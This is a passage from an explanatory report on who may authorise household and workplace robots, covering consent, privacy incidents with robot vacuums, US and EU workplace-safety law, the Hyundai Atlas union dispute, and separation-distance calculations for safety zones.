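The owner in the living-room example wrote the whole scope alone. In most homes the robot also moves among people who didn't buy it, such as a partner, children, a lodger, a paid carer, a cleaner and guests. Buying a robot gives the owner no new control over these people's bodies, bedrooms or belongings. Similarly, a landlord can't enter a tenant's bedroom whenever he likes, whether in person or by sending a robot.

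"The owner decides" is also too broad a rule, because it matters far more who allows the robot to lift a grandmother out of the bath than who tells it to vacuum on Tuesdays. The table shows one possible way to divide up the decisions, with a default for when people disagree.

| Decision | Who could make it | Default if people disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Chores in shared rooms | Any adult resident | The robot points out the conflict and waits |
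| Stopping the robot | Anyone present, including children and guests | It puts down its load safely and stops |
| Entering a bedroom | Whoever sleeps there, or a parent for a young child | It stays out |
| Handling belongings | Their owner | It leaves them alone |
| Touching a person | That person, or someone with legal authority over their care | No contact |
| Recording | Everyone in view or earshot | No recording |
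| Changing these rules | All adult residents together | The old rule stays |

### Commands and vetoes

*LUDIUS* (2026), a test of social behaviour for household robots, sets a sensible standard for conflicting requests. The robot should name the people affected or the household rule, then propose a compromise, suggest an order for taking turns, or refuse. Simply carrying out one side's request counts as a failure. In one example, A has asked for scissors, but B picks up the only pair just before the robot reaches them, so the robot tells B that A asked for them. This standard is better than obeying whoever spoke last, but it doesn't settle whose request prevails if neither person will give way.

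Stopping the robot should need less authority than starting it, because a wrong command can start a fire, while an unnecessary stop usually just leaves a chore unfinished. A young child may stop the robot over and over, so an adult needs a way to restart the chore. But restarting shouldn't override someone who objected to the robot touching them or entering their room.

To give people different powers, the robot has to know who is speaking. In *Designing Robots for Families* (2026), several families who had a robot at home to remind them about routines reported that it had trouble sensing who was present. Better recognition would probably require storing faces or voices, including those of guests, which creates a new privacy problem. A household can reduce the need for recognition by using a PIN for risky commands and a stop button that works for anybody.

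The robot can also favor one member of the household over another. In the same study, one mother liked how it reinforced her message about family cooperation while she was making dinner. Another parent recalled that it came over during an argument and told a joke to lighten the mood. Both cases were harmless, but whoever sets the reminders can use the robot to reinforce what they tell the rest of the household. If a controlling partner manages the account, the robot could report when the other partner came home and who came with her.

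A robot may not follow a household's priorities even when told what they are. Han, Kim and Jo (2026), in *RobotValues*, tested ten vision-language models of the kind used as robot planners on 8,707 household scenes, each offering several actions that favoured different values. By default, the models tended to choose safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy. When the researchers told the models to put first a value that conflicted with their default choice, the models chose correctly in only 13% to 25% of cases, while random guessing would have scored about 20%.

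The scenes were synthetic and most of the models were small, so a frontier model may do better. After Han and colleagues trained one model on their scenes, its score in the conflicting cases rose from 18% to 78%. That would still leave more than one wrong choice in five, which is another reason not to let the planner decide whether the robot may enter a closed bedroom.

### What a child may ask for

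Levinson, McKinney and colleagues (2024), in *Our business, not the robot’s*, ran workshops with eight families at a science museum and analysed the responses of six, with children aged 7 to 11. They left out younger children, who couldn't engage meaningfully with the questions. Parents and children first answered separately whether Haru, a tabletop robot, should do various things in a kitchen, a dining room and a bedroom. Then each family had to agree on its answers.

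Before discussing the questions together, parents and children agreed on about half of them, and the children said yes more often. Their joint answers mostly matched the parents' original ones. In the bedroom scenarios, the final answer matched the parent's 64% of the time and the child's 20%. For homework, the figures were 38% and 44%, and parents often yielded when the child had a reason.

Families were asked whether the robot should tell parents, if they ask, that a child ate an extra cookie. One daughter said yes, but her mother wanted to hear the truth from her and answered, "A robot doesn't need to tattle on you." The scope should therefore state who may ask the robot about somebody else. Every family refused to let the robot tell a toy company what toy a child wanted.

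The six families had chosen to attend a robotics workshop, and they discussed imaginary scenes with a robot that can't fetch anything. The results support giving children a say over their own homework and toys, but they don't show what a child should be able to ask of a robot with arms. A cautious rule would let children ask for help with their own things but require an adult's permission for anything involving heat, blades, medicines, locked cupboards or the front door. No child should be able to order the robot to hold a sibling down. Under this rule, a nine-year-old could have the robot pick up Lego but not make toast.

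### Consent to touch, and residents with dementia

An owner can consent to being touched by their own robot, but can't consent for a partner or a guest. Consent should be specific. Someone who accepts help out of a chair hasn't agreed to be washed. China has drafted a rule on consent to intimate contact. People must be able to withdraw consent halfway through, and pulling away should count as withdrawal even if they say nothing. If the person is half standing, the robot should lower them to the nearest safe seat before letting go.

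Dementia makes this harder because a person may be able to make one decision but not another. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can decide for themselves and treats capacity as specific to each decision. A woman with dementia may understand a robot's offer to help her stand but not that it sends video of her bedroom to a company's servers. If she can't make a decision, whoever makes it for her must act in her best interests, consider her wishes and look for less restrictive options. A daughter with authority over her mother's money may be able to buy the robot, but she needs separate authority to make decisions about her mother's care.

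Suppose the mother agrees in March that the robot may help her stand, and in October she pushes its arm away. The robot should make sure she is stable, back off and call a carer, not rely on her earlier agreement. If she refuses every wash for a week, somebody has to decide what to do, as they would without a robot. That person should be there to talk to her and see whether she is frightened. If the robot overcame her resistance because of an instruction given earlier, it would be using force with nobody present to judge whether it was justified.

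*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) describes how an older resident and the people around them can want different things. Clinicians may ask for detailed data while residents want strict limits on recording. Staff may value automation that saves time, while families may prefer human contact. A care home has on-site staff, procedures and clinical governance to deal with these conflicts, but a private home usually has none of these, and a relative often sets up the equipment.

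Their chapter is a technical review, so it doesn't show which arrangement residents prefer. It recommends short prompts, visible signs of what the robot is sensing, and personal settings that people can undo. These are good ideas for someone who is hard of hearing or new to computers, but they work less well for someone who can't remember what the signs mean.

### Movement is data collection

A robot that enters a bedroom with its camera on will film the room, so permission to enter is also permission to collect data unless its terms specify which sensors stay on, what the robot keeps and who sees it, including any remote staff helping with a task. Even a robot vacuum without a camera can map the house. According to Engadget's *Robot vacuums have a major privacy problem you should be aware of*, iRobot's privacy policy says its connected models may send room names, floor types, detected objects,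 the robot's movements and details of the Wi-Fi network.

Some of this data has already leaked. In 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that contract workers hired to label training images from test versions of the Roomba had posted some of them online, including one of a woman on the toilet. iRobot said the testers had agreed to the recording. *Fostering Robots* (Pablo-Martí and Mir Fernández, 2025) cites the leak as a reason for strict controls on contractors and for removing identifying details before images leave the robot. In 2024, hackers took over Ecovacs vacuums in several American cities. Australia's ABC News reported that they shouted racist abuse through one and chased a dog with another.

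Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, discovered the largest recent case by accident while trying to steer his DJI Romo vacuum with a games controller. Lichtenberg's (2026) *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* reports that DJI's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could open live camera feeds, switch on microphones and compile floor plans of strangers' homes. He reported the fault instead of exploiting it. TRT Haber's *Robot süpürge ayarı yaparken 24 ülkeden 7 bin kameraya erişim sağladı* relays DJI's statement that it identified the problem in late January 2026 and fixed it with two automatic updates by 10 February. DJI also claimed that most of the access it detected came from researchers testing their own devices.

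In another 2026 case, a researcher found that SharkNinja's cloud service didn't properly separate one customer's vacuum from another's, which could expose camera feeds, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords. There is no documented theft of images, and an attacker would first need physical access to one compatible vacuum. The researcher saw more than 1.5 million Shark devices in one region in a day, though not all were necessarily vulnerable. The researcher told SharkNinja in March, but the company still hadn't fixed the fault when Digital Trends published *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk*.

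In both 2026 cases the fault was on the maker's servers. A careful owner with a strong password could not have fixed it.

### How privacy safeguards fail

**Household consent** usually means that one person taps "accept" while setting up the robot, and nobody asks the others, such as a lodger. That person may also want to use the robot to watch someone. For example, a son may buy a robot for his father and keep the account on his own phone. *Who Owns the Robot?* (Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues, 2025) describes three workshops at Cambridge where 22 participants discussed robots that coach people in wellbeing. Participants used "who owns the robot" as shorthand for who controls its data, and some said this would affect whether they used it. Longer explanations may not help much. When Levinson and colleagues told families which sensors the robot would use for each task, the families' answers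 didn't change significantly, though six families are too few to rule out an effect.

**Visitor notice** tells people about the robot before it records them. Erin Relford, a Google privacy engineer writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, recommends notices at entrances, with a contact for questions, and lights or sounds that signal when cameras and microphones are on. Her advice is mainly for public places, but a sign by the front door would work in a home too. However, guests would see the sign only when they arrive, and a plumber or carer who objects may lose the job. Pablo-Martí and Mir Fernández also propose letting visitors opt out of recording. But the robot would have to recognise a visitor to avoid recording them, so it's simpler to park it until visitors leave.

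Making a room off limits keeps the robot out, but its camera can still record the room through an open door, and its microphone can pick up sound through a closed one. A rule about a private room should therefore also limit what the camera records, for instance by turning it away or blanking that part of the image. The boundary also depends on the robot locating itself correctly.

Blurring software hides faces before anyone sees the images, but it can miss some. Suppose it finds 99% of faces and the robot saves ten images a second. A guest who faces the camera for one minute appears in 600 images, and on average six of them show the guest's face unblurred. Blurring also leaves clothes, tattoos and the family photographs on the wall visible, and Relford warns that people can sometimes be identified even after good anonymisation. If the blurring happens on the company's servers, the robot must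 first send the unblurred images out of the house.

**On-device processing** means the robot processes images itself instead of sending them elsewhere. Engadget describes a vacuum from the company Matic that works this way and sends its maps to the owner's phone over the home Wi-Fi. With explicit consent, data can also pass through an encrypted cloud connection so the owner can use the app away from home. Partial protection can be misleading. The Romo stored its room maps locally, which DroneXL (2026) had praised as "privacy by design", but this did not protect the live camera feed. On-device processing is also harder for general-purpose robots. If the planner is a frontier model that runs on remote servers, such as GPT-6 Astra, the robot has to send out its camera images to decide what to do.

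**Deletion** comes last and can undo only some of the harm. After the owner deletes a video from the app, copies may remain in backups or with a contractor. If the company has already trained a model on the video, removing the video's influence may be impossible, a problem Axelsson and colleagues raise about Europe's right to be forgotten. Deletion is most useful when it happens automatically after a few hours, before anybody has made a copy.

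### The law inside the home

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity", and UK law has the same exception. If Anna's robot films her friend Ben at dinner and Anna keeps the video to herself, Ben has no claim against her under the GDPR. The exception doesn't cover the robot's manufacturer. If the manufacturer receives the video and uses it to train its models, it needs a legal basis, and Ben can ask what it holds about him.

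The exception has limits for Anna too. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in Ryneš that it didn't cover a home security camera that also filmed a public footpath. The exception also wouldn't cover publishing the dinner video for anyone to watch. It is less clear whether it applies when the robot films a cleaner or carer, because Anna's home is also their workplace. Other laws, such as those against voyeurism and harassment, still apply to household cameras.

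The United States has no single privacy law for home robots. A litigator writing on Mondaq in 2026 counts about 20 state privacy frameworks that a company may have to follow, none of them designed for a machine that watches, listens and maps continuously. Illinois has one of the strictest rules, requiring companies to get informed written consent before collecting biometric identifiers, with damages of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. If a robot scanned the faces of 12 dinner guests without consent, and each guest counted as one violation, the company could owe $12,000 to $60,000. The litigator expects lawsuits over robots that scan faces and analyse how people walk. The claim about faces looks stronger, because the Illinois law lists face geometry and doesn't mention gait.

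A federal rule requires companies to get verifiable parental consent before collecting data from children under 13. It covers services aimed at children and companies that know they are dealing with a child. The maker of a general household robot might argue that neither applies. That argument is weaker if the robot recognises children so that it can move more carefully around them, and reports their presence to the maker. Visiting children are another gap, because the robot's owner can't consent on their parents' behalf.

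According to Mondaq, homeowner's insurance might cover a guest's injuries if a robot hurts them, but it probably doesn't cover the homeowner's liability for collecting that guest's data.

### Household choice, and protections no owner can waive

There is a good case for letting households make their own rules. They know who sleeps badly, who hates cameras and which drawer holds the medicines. Households also differ in what their members disagree about. In the museum workshops, two families agreed on most bedroom questions, while one mother and son agreed on none. A law that banned robots from bedrooms would prevent a disabled man from using one to get dressed without waiting for a carer. An older woman may reasonably prefer a camera in her kitchen to moving into a care home. Enforcing detailed rules inside homes would also require inspections, which would themselves invade privacy.

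But this case is strongest when the people who choose also bear the consequences. A toddler, a resident with advanced dementia or a frightened partner can't bargain with the owner on equal terms, and a lodger who objects may have to find another room. A guest may not know there is anything to discuss. Agreement within a household also can't prevent a fault on the maker's servers.

A rule that lets people waive protections for themselves but not for others can meet both arguments. The disabled man may let the robot into his own bedroom and allow it to touch him, but he may not give it the same permissions over his flatmate. A few protections would apply in every home: anyone can stop the robot, it doesn't touch a person who refuses, it stays out of other people's private rooms without their permission, and it never records secretly. Makers can build much of this into the product, with a stop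 button and a recording light that the owner can't disable, so nobody has to inspect the home. The household can decide everything else, such as when the robot vacuums.

Suppose a father with early dementia keeps switching off the robot's kitchen camera, and his daughter wants it on because he has twice left the gas burning. If he understands the risk, the camera should stay off, even though his daughter bought the robot and will be called if something goes wrong. A gas shut-off valve would protect him without filming him, so the family should try that first.

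## Who gives permission in a workplace

An employer who switched on a robot without assessing anything first would probably be breaking the law, although a family can do this at home. In a workplace, one organisation controls the site, knows who works there and can train them, and a factory or warehouse can keep the public out, so it is clearer than in a home who decides whether a robot may start work. But the employer who decides also gains most from the robot, while the people working beside it bear most of the risk of injury and may lose their jobs to it.

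### How a robot gets onto a site

Factories have been bringing in robots for decades, and the maker, an integrator and the employer usually share the work. The integrator turns a bare robot into a working installation by adding grippers, sensors, fences and software. OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, describes most of the steps in its Technical Manual. Suppose a warehouse wants a robot arm to lift plastic boxes from a shelf onto a conveyor.

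| Step | What happens | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's information | The maker describes safe operation and maintenance, including the arm's reach and load | Maker |
| Risk assessment | A team lists every task, including clearing jams, with its hazards and safeguards | Integrator, who gives the results to the employer |
| Layout and zones | The integrator limits where the arm can go and decides what stops it when someone enters | Integrator |
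| Training | Operators, cleaners and repair staff learn the procedures and show that they can follow them | Employer |
| Trial operation | The integrator tests the arm on the real floor with the real conveyor | Integrator, with the employer verifying |
| Sign-off | The assessment team signs the document and the employer lets work begin | Employer |
| Reassessment | The employer repeats checks regularly and reviews the assessment after any change | Employer |

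The manual warns employers not to rely on the integrator's word or a quick look round. It also calls for separate assessments of two identical robots in the same plant, because one may stand next to a wall, where it could trap somebody, and the other next to a walkway.

Some trials start away from the site where the robot will work. *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (Lee, 2026) describes a centre in Georgia where Hyundai trains and tests Atlas, a humanoid made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, in copies of its production areas. Tests there can show whether Atlas can do a job, but the factory still needs its own trial to show how people move around the real site, such as who takes a short cut through an aisle at the end of a shift.

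American standards now divide responsibility in a similar way. The 2025 edition of R15.06, the US standard for industrial robots, has a new part for companies that use these robots. The Robot Report says it covers requirements missing from the international standards. According to Robotics & Automation News (2026), the part was added because safety risks often come from how people use, reconfigure and maintain a robot rather than from the robot itself. ANSI, the American standards institute, describes a similar series for mobile robots, with a part on user responsibilities dated 2026. OSHA's manual still refers to the 2012 edition of R15.06.

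### A new job every week

Suppose the warehouse buys a humanoid robot, and a supervisor gives it a new job every Monday: first moving boxes, then wiping benches with solvent, then loading a cutting machine. The maker's figures for reach and strength still hold, but the risk assessment for moving boxes doesn't cover flammable vapour or blades. The benches also lack the yellow line that workers know to stay behind at the conveyor.

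The new job also has no outside integrator. OSHA's manual treats an employer that integrates its own robots as the integrator, with all of the integrator's duties. By that reasoning, a supervisor who tells the robot to wipe the benches has designed a new robot installation, perhaps without realising it.

Repeating the whole sequence every week would be impractical. If assessment, training and testing took six days of an engineer's time, one robot would need 312 days of work a year, more than a full-time engineer works. The robot would also spend much of its time in the most dangerous phase. The manual cites studies from Sweden and Japan indicating that many robot accidents happen during installation, testing, programming and maintenance, when people are close to a machine whose movements they don't yet know.

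Some existing checks would also miss the change. The manual suggests comparing checksums, which are short codes that change when someone alters the robot's safety settings. But a new instruction or planner could leave those settings, and therefore the checksum, unchanged.

Assessing a group of similar jobs together is more practical. For example, the employer could approve moving closed boxes of up to 5 kg between any of six marked stations, after checking the worst station and the heaviest box. The supervisor could then reassign the robot among those stations without a new assessment. The approval would not cover solvent or blades, and only a named person with safety training could extend it. Eide and Holt's grants similarly tie permission to one kind of task at one site.

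### Employer duties in the United States

OSHA has no specific standards for the robotics industry, according to its *Robotics* page, which also lists no guidance for humanoids. Employers must still follow general rules, such as those on guarding machines, and the general duty clause, which OSHA's *Laws and Regulations* summarises as a duty to keep the workplace free of serious recognised hazards. The National Law Review's *Implementing AI as a Safety Program Ally in Manufacturing Settings* points out that an employer can't hand this duty to a vendor or an algorithm.

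The clause covers only "recognised" hazards, which makes it harder to apply to new machines. To defend a citation, OSHA generally has to show that the employer or its industry knew of the hazard, that it was likely to cause death or serious harm, and that there was a feasible way to reduce it. The risk of a heavy humanoid falling onto someone should qualify easily. It would be harder to show that anyone had recognised the danger of a planning error that makes a robot respond to "pass me the cutter" by holding out the blade. An employer's own risk assessment can serve as evidence that it knew of a hazard, which gives a careless employer a reason not to write one.

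OSHA's manual is not a rule, but the law firm Orr & Reno says in *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots* that the agency may use it to support a citation. An employer that ignores the manual therefore takes a legal risk as well as a physical one.

Some binding rules fit humanoids badly. Before servicing a machine, workers normally have to cut its power and lock the switch, a procedure called lockout. Mondaq's *ABA OSHA Midwinter Meeting* reports that panellists at a lawyers' meeting complained that these rules assume simple machinery. A humanoid carries its own battery, and cutting the power while it is standing may make it fall on the person repairing it.

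In November 2026, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which does research but doesn't set rules, asked the public what it should study about humanoids at work. Its eight questions include which hazards deserve most attention, how humanoids affect workers' trust and workload, and which tests would show how safe the robots are in realistic conditions. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that comments close on 22 February 2027. Employers who bring in humanoids before then will have to answer many of these questions themselves.

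### Employer duties in the European Union

Employers' main duties in the EU also come from general laws. A 1989 directive on safety at work requires employers to assess risks, tackle them at the source where possible, and train workers when new equipment or technology is introduced. Employers remain responsible even if they hire outside experts. Each member state writes these requirements into its own law and may add stricter ones.

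A 2009 directive on work equipment requires employers to provide equipment that suits the job and the place. If the equipment's safety depends on installation, a competent person must inspect it before first use and again after assembly at a new location. This inspection rule works well for a robot arm bolted to the floor. But a humanoid can walk from packing to the paint shop without being reassembled, so an employer could read the rule as not applying. The employer must still assess the risks of the move, because the paint shop has its own hazards.

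The EU and the United States differ most clearly on consultation. EU employers must consult workers or their representatives about the safety consequences of new technology while they are still planning it, though they don't need the workers' agreement. OSHA's manual only recommends including affected workers in the risk assessment. That is a missed opportunity, because a night cleaner may be the only person who knows that people prop open the fire door and walk through the robot's zone.

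### What workers can refuse

Workers can refuse work that puts them in immediate danger much more easily than they can refuse a robot. Under the 1989 directive, an EU employer may not penalise a worker for leaving their workstation when faced with serious, imminent and unavoidable danger. The main US regulation protects a worker who refuses a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury and have no reasonable alternative. It applies only if there is too little time to get help from OSHA and the worker has, where possible, asked the employer to fix the problem. Workers who refuse together may have wider protection under labour law.

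Suppose a humanoid robot has fallen twice in one morning, and a manager tells a packer to keep working beside it. The packer has a good case for stepping away. If the robot works smoothly and the packer simply dislikes it, or expects it to take over the packing next year, neither rule helps, and those objections have to go through bargaining.

### The Hyundai dispute over Atlas

The largest test so far came in South Korea, where Hyundai's union declared in January 2026 that "not a single Atlas robot" would enter the factory floor without an agreement (Chea, 2026, *Optimus joins Tesla’s line, but Atlas can’t even cross Hyundai’s plant*). The union said that the robots would give a profit-seeking company a convenient excuse not to hire people. Hyundai plans to use about 25,000 of them in all, starting at its plant in Georgia in 2028 and then at other factories.

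In the annual wage talks, Hyundai Motor's union demanded guaranteed employment and working conditions in connection with AI. *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (Lee, 2026) reports that in June more than 86% of the union's roughly 40,000 members voted to strike. On 21 August they held their first full-day strike in ten years. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) cites industry estimates that the year's strikes led to the loss of around 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won in sales. The dispute over robots accounts for only part of that loss, because the union also wanted 30% of the previous year's net profit as bonuses.

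Hyundai and its union reached a deal on 25 August. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai Motor union approves wage deal* reports that 61.5% of those who voted accepted it. The deal raises pay and provides for 500 new technical workers by 2028. According to The Straits Times' *Hyundai Motor’s union reaches tentative wage deal, averting more strikes*, the two sides agreed to discuss employment when the company rolls out new businesses, and Hyundai says it will share information about new projects. The reported terms on robots are much weaker than the union's demand, with no job guarantee linked to robots and no union veto over Atlas.

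The union therefore won a right to talk, and it may have limited power over the first deployment because that will be at an American plant whose workers it doesn't represent. The harder negotiation will probably come when Hyundai wants to put Atlas on a Korean production line.

Hyundai has serious reasons for wanting the robots. Its operating profit fell by 30.8% in the first quarter of 2026 after new US tariffs, and Chinese carmakers are growing quickly. Management calls robotics essential to the company's survival and says the union agrees. Chea adds that Tesla, which has no company-wide union, is already testing its own humanoid at its Texas factory. A company that refuses robots while its rivals use them well could cut more jobs than the robots would have replaced.

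How well they work is less certain. Chea reports that a Figure AI humanoid worked ten hours a day on weekdays for 11 months at a BMW plant, handling 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours. But 1,250 hours is only 125 ten-hour days, about half the weekdays in that period.

Chea also suggests that strong European unions haven't obstructed humanoids, citing BMW and Mercedes-Benz. But BMW's trial took place in South Carolina and Mercedes-Benz's in Hungary, so neither shows how workers in a German plant would respond. Susanne Bieller, general secretary of the IFR, told Chea's newspaper that German unions understand the benefits. She speaks for the robot industry, but she may be right. One possible reason is that German law lets employees elect works councils with a say over many workplace decisions, and people may accept a robot more readily when they have helped set the terms of its use.

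Local governments may also require businesses to get permission. In September 2026, San Mateo County in California advanced a permit scheme for businesses using battery-powered robots that operate around workers or the public at least partly without human control. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *San Mateo County Advances Worker Protections for Autonomous Robots* (2026), an applicant would have to disclose the robot's safety record and recalls. If workers were displaced, the business would have to offer them another job at equal or better pay, give them 60 days' notice plus severance, or pay into a retraining fund. The scheme would apply only outside the county's cities, and it still needed a final vote. It would make replacing workers more expensive but would not give them the power to prevent it. Businesses could choose among the three options, and many would presumably choose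 the cheapest.

### Robots that watch workers

A robot has to detect people to avoid hitting them, and its records of those detections can easily become records of how people work. Suppose a warehouse robot stops whenever someone crosses its lane, and logs the time and place. A picker whose shelves are across the lane may cause 40 stops in a shift. A manager who sees only the log could conclude that the picker is getting in the way, when the layout is at fault.

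Employers have good reasons to use some of this data. The National Law Review describes cameras that spot missing hard hats and systems that warn people who walk into dangerous areas. But employees worry about excessive surveillance and about whether software or a person decides on discipline, according to Mondaq's account of the lawyers' meeting. The panellists warned employers that OSHA might obtain such footage in an inspection and use it to issue more citations.

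European employers face tighter limits. The GDPR's household exception doesn't cover a company filming its staff. Employers usually can't rely on workers' consent either, because someone who fears for their job can't refuse freely. The company therefore needs another legal basis, and it must collect no more data than it needs. The EU's AI Act also bans systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, so a robot may slow down when a worker is close but may not report that she looks bored. In Germany, a works council has to agree to any technology capable of monitoring staff, and an arbitration panel decides if the council and employer can't agree. This gives German workers bargaining power over a humanoid with cameras, though they can't ban robots as such.

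A sensible rule would be to use the robot's data on people only for safety, delete it after a few days unless there has been an accident or near miss, and never rank workers by how often they stop the robot. Otherwise people will hesitate to press the stop button, and hesitating is far more dangerous than losing a few minutes of work.

### Hospitals, care homes, shops and hotels

The factory procedure depends on training, and a hospital can't train a visitor who arrives upset and in a hurry. The international standard for integrating industrial robots also excludes medical uses, healthcare and service robots, according to BSI, the British standards body. A hospital can still follow the same steps as a factory, but meeting that standard doesn't show that a robot is safe on a ward.

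Employers can't train customers to work around a robot, so they have to set stricter limits on the robot instead. The easiest way is to keep it apart from people by place or time. A humanoid can restock a supermarket at night under much the same permission as in a warehouse. During the day, there may be small children at the same shelves, so the shop needs a new assessment or should keep the robot in the stockroom. Galbot's pharmacy robots are easier to separate from customers where they can work behind a counter.

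Worker-safety law may not protect a toddler in a shop. The US general duty clause covers only employees, while Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 also requires employers to protect anyone else their work may affect. American shops still have a reason to be careful, because an injured customer can sue.

An employer's approval also doesn't replace other people's consent. A care home can approve a robot for its corridors, but residents still decide whether it may enter their bedrooms, and the rules about touch are the same as in a private home. A hotel may send a cleaning robot into an empty room between guests, but during a stay it should need the guest's permission. Staff need protection too. If lifting a resident normally takes two carers, a manager who is short of staff may be tempted to count the robot as one of them. The risk assessment should state whether that is allowed, so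 that a carer doesn't have to argue about it alone on a night shift.

### When a carer works in someone's home

A private home can also be a workplace, and the law is weakest there. OSHA doesn't apply the US safety law to people who privately hire someone for ordinary household tasks such as cleaning or childcare. The EU's 1989 directive excludes domestic servants, though some countries, including Spain, have extended protection to them. A carer hired directly by a family may work beside a humanoid robot that nobody has assessed for safety.

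An agency that employs the carer keeps its duties as an employer but doesn't control the house or own the robot. It should ask about robots before the first visit, as it might ask about a dangerous dog, and agree with the household on what the robot may do while the carer is there. The simplest default is to park the robot and turn off its camera.

That default fails when the client depends on the robot. Suppose a carer visits a man who uses his own humanoid to help him stand, and she is afraid of it. He may choose to let the robot lift him, but he can't make her come within its reach. The agency could have her wait outside the robot's reach during the lift, if someone has checked that he is safe without her help, or send a carer trained to work with the robot. If the agency can do neither, it should bring a hoist.

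## Limits on movement: zones, speed, distance and force

A carer who waits outside a robot's reach is safe only if something stops the robot from coming closer. A written scope can't do that without a map, distance sensors, a cap on the robot's force, or a closed door. Engineers can state and test these limits in metres, seconds and newtons.

### Keeping a robot out of a room

To stay out of a bedroom, a robot needs a map and must estimate its position on it, which engineers call localisation. It usually builds the map on its first trips round the home, by measuring the distance to walls and furniture with a laser or camera. It then estimates its position by counting wheel turns or steps from the last known point. This estimate drifts, because wheels slip on rugs, so the software keeps correcting it by comparing new sensor readings with the map. When the owner draws a rectangle over the bedroom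 in an app, the navigation software stops planning routes through it.

The rectangle works only while the robot's position estimate is right. If the estimated heading is off by 2 degrees, then after 5 metres the robot is about 17 cm to one side of where its software places it. That could matter at the top of a staircase, though it hardly matters at a bedroom door. Errors can be larger after somebody carries the robot to another room or moves the furniture, because the software may match the robot's surroundings to the wrong part of the map. The robot could then drive into the bedroom while the app shows it in the hall. The rectangle also limits only the robot's base, so an arm can still reach across the line.

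Factories use safety-rated functions for the limits that protect people. Designers calculate how often such a function will fail dangerously, and the function checks itself for faults and stops the machine if it finds one. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot moves at full speed while both fields are empty, slows as a person crosses the outer field, and stops when the person enters the inner one. If the inner field ends 1 metre from the robot and the outer field ends at 2 metres, the robot runs at half speed when a person is 1.5 metres away.

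IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* gives the default reliability for this kind of stop as "performance level d", which allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. A robot that runs 2,000 hours a year would average at least 500 years between dangerous failures, but a fleet of 100,000 such robots could have up to 200 a year. A zone set in an app normally comes with no such figure, so its owner can't estimate how often it will fail.

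The figure doesn't cover mistakes in the layout. A scanner that sweeps a flat plane at shin height will detect a person's legs but not the head of someone leaning over a bench, and it won't protect people if the walkway has moved since the installer drew the field. *Data-Driven Configuration* proposes addressing the second problem by using cameras to track where people stand over time and software to suggest new fields from the record.

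| Limit | What enforces it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Zone in an app | Navigation software and the position estimate | The robot mislocates itself, a new map deletes the zone, or an arm reaches across |
| Safety-rated zone | A self-checking sensor and controller | The installer draws it in the wrong place, a person is out of view, or a rare fault goes undetected |
| Door, gate or fence | Wood or steel | Someone leaves it open, or a robot with arms opens it |

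The international standards body ISO (2025) lists mechanical and software-based limits as separate measures in its standard for industrial robots. In a home, the choice between them should depend on what happens if the limit fails. A zone set in an app is good enough for a study full of loose cables. For the stairs or a room where a baby sleeps, the family should shut a gate or door and check that the robot can't open it.

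### How far away is far enough

A robot will encounter people in the rooms it is allowed to enter. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot so that it is stationary before a person can reach it. The distance needed depends on what happens after a person starts walking towards the moving robot.

For a short reaction time *T*, the sensors and controller are still working out that someone is coming, and the robot carries on at its speed *R*. It then brakes for a time *B*. The person keeps walking at speed *H* during both. If the robot brakes evenly, its average speed while braking is half of *R*, so the distance needed is

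*S* = *H*(*T* + *B*) + *RT* + ½*RB* + *A*

where *A* stands for the allowances. The published formula has the same terms, as *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets out, with *A* split into an intrusion distance and two margins for errors in locating the person and the robot. The intrusion distance is how far part of a body can get into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Maintaining a Safe Distance to Humans* (2021) notes that it depends on how somebody has mounted the sensor as well as on the type.

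Engineers generally assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. According to Motion and Mechatronics, the current ISO standard on placing safeguards uses this figure for walking and 2 metres per second for a reaching arm. The table shows the formula's results for robots moving at 1 and 0.3 metres per second, both with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds.

| Part of the distance | 1 m/s, brakes in 0.4 s | 0.3 m/s, brakes in 0.15 s |
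|---|---|---|
| Person walks | 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.80 m | 1.6 × 0.25 = 0.40 m |
| Robot moves before braking | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 m |
| Robot moves while braking | ½ × 1 × 0.4 = 0.20 m | ½ × 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.02 m |
| Allowances | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Total | 1.40 m | 0.75 m |

Cutting the robot's speed by 70% reduces the required separation distance by less than half, because almost all of the remaining distance comes from the allowances and how far the person walks before the robot stops. Faster sensors and brakes would then shorten the distance more than slowing the robot further.

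The required distance also depends heavily on how fast the person is assumed to move. ISO (2010) stated that the approach speeds in its standard excluded running, jumping and falling. A child running at 3 metres per second would need 2.1 metres of separation from the faster robot instead of 1.4. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* assumes only 0.8 metres per second because its workspace is small. With that speed and a sensor fine enough to detect a hand, the distance is about 0.35 metres. This may be reasonable for someone standing at a bench, but not for a hallway, where people normally walk faster than the assumed speed.

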